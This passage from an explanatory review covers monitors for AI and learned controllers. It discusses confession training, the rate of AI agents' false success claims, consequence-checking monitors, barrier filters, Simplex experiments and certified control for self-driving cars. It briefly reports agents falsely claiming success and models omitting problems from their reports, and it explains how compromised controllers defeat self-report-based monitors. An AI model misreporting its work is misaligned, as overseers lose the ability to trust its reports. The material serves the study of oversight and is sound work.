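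A separate reward also can't make a model report a problem that it doesn't recognise or that the report doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what the developers ask about but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

Although confessions are rewarded separately, training on them changes the same weights that produce the answers, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that this could in theory make the model worse at its main task. Its method puts the honest reporter in additional weights, which developers switch off while the model does its normal work. Even with separate weights, if developers use the confessions to decide which behaviour to penalise in later training, admitting a mistake may again lead to a penalty for the model.

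Finally, the argument assumes that honesty learned in training will last after deployment. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computation and data. Because the judge doesn't need to know the truth in advance, Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all of a model's training tasks, so that the model doesn't learn to confess only in situations that resemble a safety test.

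### Relying on the report alone

Alves and colleagues wanted their monitor to miss at most a tenth of dangerous failures. If the unavailable search tool were the only type of failure, a monitor that relied on Astra's reports would meet that target, but one that relied on Sol's would miss more than three quarters of the failures. The two models come from the same company and are one generation apart. Engineers would have to measure the rate again for every new model, much as Terrosi and colleagues did for their lidar monitor.

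Advani's customer-service runs give a rough estimate of how many failures such a monitor would let through. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, the agents made 8,762 such claims, of which 616 were false. A monitor that accepted every claim would be wrong in about one case in 14.

False admissions would also be a problem. At a rate of 1%, the top of the range Li and colleagues report, an agent that acts 1,000 times a day would raise about 10 false alarms a day.

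A confession also comes after the action. That may be soon enough to cancel a hotel booking, but not to prevent a collision. At best, a confession could stop the next command, and only if the model could write it soon enough for the fallback to work. For most physical systems, the useful reports are therefore those made before the action. None of the experiments described here involved a real vehicle or machine, so their measured rates may not apply to one.

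The confession also comes from the same network as the answer. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model can draw on all the internal computation behind its answer, including parts it never put into words. But as with confidence scores, a single fault can make both the answer and the confession wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety arguments for systems that contain AI. At one end, engineers assume nothing about the reliability of the AI component and rely entirely on the guards around it. At the other end, they claim full confidence in the component. A monitor that relies only on the model's error reports is close to the second end, because its safety case depends on the model detecting its errors and reporting them. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs nearer the first end.

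## Monitors that check consequences or evidence instead

A monitor can check what a command would do to the plant. This requires a model of the plant and the fallback, but no model of the controller and no error reports. In another design, called certified control, the controller has to supply evidence that its command is safe, and the monitor checks that evidence. Both designs depend heavily on accurate sensing.

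### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the plant out of harm from then on. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states. If the plant is in state $x$ and executes command $u$, let $F(x, u)$ be its state at the monitor's next check. The monitor allows the command only if

$$F(x, u) \in R$$

and nothing harmful happens on the way there. Otherwise it triggers the fallback at once. If the plant starts in $R$, every command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. When a command fails the check, the plant is still in a recoverable state, so the fallback works. This argument holds for every possible controller, so it remains valid after retraining.

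Engineers can seldom calculate $R$ exactly, so they usually use a smaller region that they can show to be recoverable. This region is often part of the fallback controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller brings the plant back to its target. If the region is too small, the monitor triggers the fallback needlessly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reduces this problem by providing several fallback controllers, because one may be able to recover from a state that another can't.

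Calculating the reachable states during operation also reduces needless interventions, but according to the same paper, the calculation may not finish within the control period on a small onboard computer.

### Barrier conditions

Instead of switching to another controller, a safety filter changes the proposed command just enough to make it safe. Engineers choose a barrier function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then enforces

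$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the boundary.

For a car at speed $v$ with a stationary obstacle $d$ metres ahead, a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $a$ is the maximum braking and the brakes act without delay. If the car accelerates at rate $u$, then $\dot h = -v(1 + u/a)$, and the condition becomes

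$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 40 metres to stop. With $\gamma$ = 0.5 per second, at 80 metres from the obstacle the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. If the controller is already braking hard enough, the filter does not change its command.

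The same paper lists several drawbacks of these filters. Finding a valid barrier function is still an open problem for nonlinear plants with limited actuators. The filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and for some plants the solver may be too slow or find no solution. Near the boundary, the filter can also switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators.

Gradually blending the controller's command with the fallback's makes control smoother, but the two commands can cancel out. For example, if one would steer the vehicle left around an obstacle and the other would steer it right, their average steers it straight into the obstacle.

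### One function or the whole aircraft

The NASA report by Alves and colleagues describes monitors at two levels. Engineers need to know precisely what the fuel-management system should do before they can build a monitor for it. The monitor in the report's risk formula only has to detect danger to the whole aircraft, whether the pilot or the automation caused it.

A whole-aircraft monitor might check whether the aircraft can still climb over the terrain ahead. It could respond to a descent towards a hillside without identifying the faulty component.

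The disadvantage of checking consequences is that the monitor may act later. A fuel monitor could detect a leak hours before the aircraft was in danger, while a terrain monitor acts when there is little time left. The terrain monitor also needs the aircraft's position, its speed and a map of the ground, and an error in any of these could make a dangerous descent appear safe.

### Braking with a wrong distance

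A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ metres}.$$

A monitor that triggers the brakes at 50 metres therefore stops the car just in time.

Now suppose that the perception system overstates the distance by 10 metres. When the monitor acts at an apparent 50 metres, the obstacle is really 40 metres away. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 30 metres for braking. It hits the obstacle at

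$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 30} = 10 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The monitor has correctly applied a rule that is right for the distance it received. If engineers can show that the error in that distance never exceeds 10 metres, they can make the monitor act at an apparent 60 metres. But if the perception system misses the obstacle completely, no margin helps and the car hits it at full speed.

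The model of the plant must also be correct. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor acts at 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, even though the measured distance is correct.

The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. If the controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during that half second, the car would need almost 57 metres to stop. The monitor has to allow for the worst command that could still reach the plant, but it doesn't have to predict what the controller will do.

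Checking consequences therefore spares engineers from having to understand the controller, but the monitor needs accurate knowledge of the state of the world.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tests monitors of this kind on two machines. In one experiment, a neural network with 769 parameters balanced a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. The state consisted of the angles of the arm and the pendulum, which sensors measured, and their rotation speeds. The fallback was a conventional linear controller.

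Nesti and colleagues estimated the region from which the fallback could recover as

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1,$$

where $x$ is the difference between the current state and perfect balance, and $P$ is a matrix that makes the region as large as the method allows. The left-hand side is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor switched to the fallback when this number reached 1 and returned control to the network once it fell below 0.1. Using two thresholds prevented rapid switching back and forth.

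The monitor took less than half a microsecond to calculate the number. The network's command took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period, including communication, so the monitor also checked that a new command had arrived in time. In one recorded run, the network lost control after a push and the pendulum began to tip over. The monitor switched to the fallback, which restored the balance, and the network then resumed control.

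The monitor checked the pendulum's current state, not the state the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next state, because a bad command could take the pendulum from inside the estimated region to a state beyond recovery in one step. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the estimated region was much smaller than the real one. They report that the omission never caused a failure in their experiments.

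They also simulated recoveries from many points on the region's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the fallback succeeded every time. They point out that sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

In the other experiment, a neural network drove a small rover along a corridor about 2 metres wide. Nobody had equations that covered everything the rover might meet, so the monitor used lidar to keep it away from obstacles. Conventional code reduced each lidar scan to three distances: ahead, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it.

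Nesti and colleagues tested the forward limits by driving the rover towards a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. The rover stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it during a normal run, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, which normally stayed below 1 metre per second. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it where necessary, and it finished the course.

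These were individual demonstrations with no reported failure rates. Nesti and colleagues set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on that floor. They kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in such a narrow corridor.

The network steered using the same three distances as the monitor, so if the lidar processing had missed an obstacle, neither would have reacted to it. The pendulum's monitor had an easier task because its sensors measured almost everything that mattered.

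### Guards with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of information that a monitor needs about the world. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. The local model describes what is currently around the plant, such as where the pedestrians are. Engineers can write and check the domain model, but in a self-driving car, machine learning usually builds the local model from sensor data.

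They call a system assuredly guarded if its guards don't use machine learning, and unassuredly guarded if the guards depend on it, typically for perception. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation can check its position and conventional guidance can turn it back, whatever the learned controller does. On a public road, a guard that relies on learned perception may check each manoeuvre correctly against a local model that omits a pedestrian, and so fail to detect the danger.

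Sometimes engineers can change the task so that a conventional guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would no longer need sophisticated perception.

A simple emergency braking system could serve as the conventional guard for a car on ordinary roads, but collisions with something ahead are only one kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

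A guard that intervenes abruptly also affects how the main controller should drive. For example, the controller might correctly identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and decide to drive over it, but the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add an intermediate safety layer, which might use machine learning and could change lanes early as a precaution.

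Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system is meant to keep the plant within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act. The intermediate layer makes emergency interventions rarer, but the safety case still depends on the conventional guard. If the intermediate layer uses the same local model as the main controller, it can't help when that model omits a pedestrian.

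### Using learned perception in the monitor

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to make a conventional guard less disruptive by letting it use some of the learned system's outputs. They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. Under stated conditions, the program is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

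$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the program.

With invented values of $k$ = 0.02 and $b$ = 0.1 metres, the program would be certain to detect a 0.6-metre-high obstacle only within 25 metres. A car with the brakes from the earlier example would have to stay below about 13.5 metres per second to stop in that distance. Perception Simplex uses this kind of reasoning to set the car's maximum safe speed.

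The earlier design can't tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane, so it may stop for something beside the road. The new monitor uses the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther away.

Bansal and colleagues tested the monitors in a driving simulator with an obstacle that the network failed to detect. To create this fault, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. Each result in the table comes from 10 runs.

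| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Collided in every run | Completed 10 of 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, completed no routes | No collisions, completed 1 of 10 routes |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, completed no routes | No collisions, completed 7 of 10 routes |

Each simulation ended when the car made an emergency stop, so the car could not go on to complete the route. In a separate test with a different simulator and planner, the monitor sent the planner the missed obstacle's location so it could choose another path. The car completed 29 of 39 routes. Rerouting worked when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the monitor's braking zone.

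The results show that lane information can prevent many needless stops, but using it makes the monitor depend partly on machine learning. Bansal and colleagues argue that the original guarantee still holds because it covers only faults in the network's obstacle detection. Faulty lane detection could let a car drift into oncoming traffic even if the monitor didn't use it, so they assume that lane detection works, just as they assume that the brakes work. They don't let the monitor use any output that the network's obstacle detection depends on. Otherwise, a program that cleans up the sensor data could delete a pedestrian, and both obstacle detectors would miss that person.

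Their own equations show what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error causes a failure directly, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle would cause one without a monitor, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error also misleads the monitor. The probability of failure is $f_1$ with the earlier design and

$$f_1 + (1 - f_1) f_2 f_3$$

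with the new one. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal, but it depends on the numbers. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% for the network alone.

Joint failures are plausible because both outputs came from the same neural network in the main test. The paper's definition of independence requires that neither output depend on the other, but allows both to depend on the same camera. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although it still holds for vehicles moving away from the car.

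### When someone manipulates the measurements

A monitor with a perfect plant model can still fail if an attacker controls some of its measurements. Suppose one distance sensor gives 50 metres and another gives 30. If either could be under attack, the monitor can't tell which is right. With a third sensor it can, as long as the attacker controls only one of the three. The monitor needs five sensors to tolerate two manipulated ones in this way.

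Al-Eryani extends this reasoning to monitors that combine different kinds of measurement over time. If an attacker can control any $q$ measurement channels, the channels left after removing any $2q$ must still provide enough information to determine whether the plant is safe. Without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the monitor to keep the plant safe.

If the condition fails, the attacker can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical measurements. Any monitor that relies on those measurements, however good its software, must then either stop a safe plant or fail to stop an unsafe one.

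The monitor only has to determine whether the plant is on the safe side of the boundary, which may take fewer sensors than reconstructing its full state. It also helps to have some channels that the attacker can't reach. If those channels determine the plant's state by themselves, the monitor still works even if the attacker corrupts all the others.

By the same reasoning, a monitor that receives only messages from the agents it checks can't tolerate even one manipulated channel, however well it detects accidental faults. A controller's self-report has the same weakness if the controller is compromised.

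### Certified control

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose a monitor that receives sensor data through the controller without having to trust it. They argue that a self-driving car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. A conventional monitor can't easily meet all three requirements, because avoiding both missed detections and false alarms takes sophisticated perception, which is hard to verify.

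Snow makes it hard to keep a lidar-based monitor simple, because lidar detects snowflakes as well as obstacles. If the monitor ignores nearby reflections until they make up 10% of the points, it may miss a motorcycle that covers less than that. With a much lower threshold, it would brake for snow. A program that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would solve the problem but make the monitor more complicated.

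In certified control, the controller does this difficult work and submits a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, the sensor readings that support it and sometimes an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to include but can't invent or alter them. If the certificate fails the monitor's checks, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

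### The lidar certificate

To continue straight ahead, the controller has to show that there is no obstacle within the car's stopping distance. Each lidar point is physical evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the place where the light was reflected. The controller removes the points it attributes to snow and submits the rest in horizontal rows. The monitor makes three checks:

1. **Distance:** every point is at least as far away as the stopping distance.
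2. **Spread:** the points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points and between rows are no larger than a set limit.

The monitor measures the gaps on an imaginary upright screen at the stopping distance. Suppose this distance is 50 metres and the largest permitted gap between points is 0.5 metres. An obstacle 0.6 metres wide and tall enough to span the gap between rows stands 40 metres ahead. From the sensor's position, it covers 0.75 metres of the screen. If the controller includes the points on the obstacle, they are too close and the distance check fails. If it omits them, the gap is at least 0.75 metres and the density check fails.

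Snowflakes are small, so removing them usually leaves only small gaps. In a complete white-out, too few points would remain and the monitor would reject the certificate.

The density check works because, if neighbouring points in a row are at most $\delta$ apart, an obstacle wider than $\delta$ that begins between two of them must extend past the second, so it covers at least one point. The same reasoning applies to the rows, with an allowance for points that lie slightly above or below their row. If every point is beyond the stopping distance, no obstacle larger than the permitted gaps in both width and height can be closer.

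### Results on a model car

Jackson and colleagues tested the certificate on a one-tenth-scale car. When they dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, the controller removed the confetti points and the monitor accepted the certificate, as long as there was enough space ahead. They then hung plastic cables in the car's path to represent fallen branches and altered the controller to remove the cables as if they were snow. The missing points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate.

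The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because about 95% of the controller's lines belonged to general-purpose libraries. Still, a verifier would have to deal with those libraries if the monitor did its own snow filtering.

*Certified Control*, an earlier paper from the same project by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, lists 82 lines for the monitor. The first monitor had to sort the points itself. Jackson and colleagues simplified it further by making the controller sort them. They proved by hand that the shorter code performs its checks correctly, and they used a theorem prover to check the argument about gaps for up to 100 points. The car ran the earlier version, which they describe as functionally indistinguishable from the shorter one.

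Chow and colleagues also tested certificates for lane lines. The monitor checked that the proposed lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. It caught several errors in recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, but it also rejected a lane because one of its lines had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they considered too slow for a real car.

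A bright reflection on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so Jackson and colleagues added a lidar check that the line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate. However, the controller also supplied the position of the ground, which the monitor could not check. They had not yet verified the code for either lane monitor.

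### What the lidar certificate assumes

The guarantee covers only obstacles larger than the permitted gaps. Chow and colleagues give a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles an hour. At that range the certificate can rule out a car ahead but not a motorcycle. Smaller gaps would rule out smaller obstacles but require more points and more time to check.

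The monitor can miss even a large object if it is thin. A tall pole may fit between two points in a row, and the arm of a parking barrier may fit between two rows. The lidar on the test car had only 16 rows, so the controller could not supply finer vertical detail. The monitor can also raise a false alarm, because a harmless paper bag can leave the same gap as a rock.

The certificate shows only that the space was clear at the time of the scan. With a stopping distance of 50 metres, the distance check would pass even if an oncoming car were 60 metres away. The certificate also relies on another method to establish where the lane is. In the published design, the certificate includes the stopping distance and the largest permitted gaps. A real monitor would need to obtain or check these values independently, because a faulty controller could otherwise weaken the test.

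Jackson and colleagues did not implement the sensor signatures. In a timing test, a method based on a shared secret signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The signed data would need a time stamp to prevent the controller from reusing an old scan of an empty road.

Signatures prove where a reading came from but not that it is true. Al-Eryani makes this point about mobile phones that accurately report a poor signal caused by an attacker. Similarly, a misaligned lidar could sign accurate measurements of the wrong part of the road. Engineers therefore still have to trust the sensors, the brakes and the software that operates them.

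### From a trusted report to a tested one

A certificate is a kind of self-report in which the controller states that its command is safe. If the controller reported only "the road is clear" with 97% confidence, the monitor would have to rely on it to detect and report its own errors. With a certificate, the monitor can reject a wrong report even if the controller hasn't detected the error. In the cable test, the controller treated the cables as snow and submitted its certificate as usual, but it could not fill the gap left by the missing points.

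The controller's errors can still cause false alarms. If it leaves out too many good points, the monitor will reject a safe command. A false alarm is acceptable if the car can slow down safely, but Jackson and colleagues concede that it is a bigger problem when the intervention is risky.

The approach works only when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For the lidar certificate, the controller has to identify which points are snow, while the monitor only compares distances. A similar certificate is hard to imagine for the claim that a pedestrian at the kerb will stay there, because no current sensor reading can establish what the pedestrian will do next.

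Jackson and colleagues also assume that the controller can justify its actions with a logical argument. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may produce nothing a monitor could check this way, so its designers would have to build or train it to supply the evidence too.
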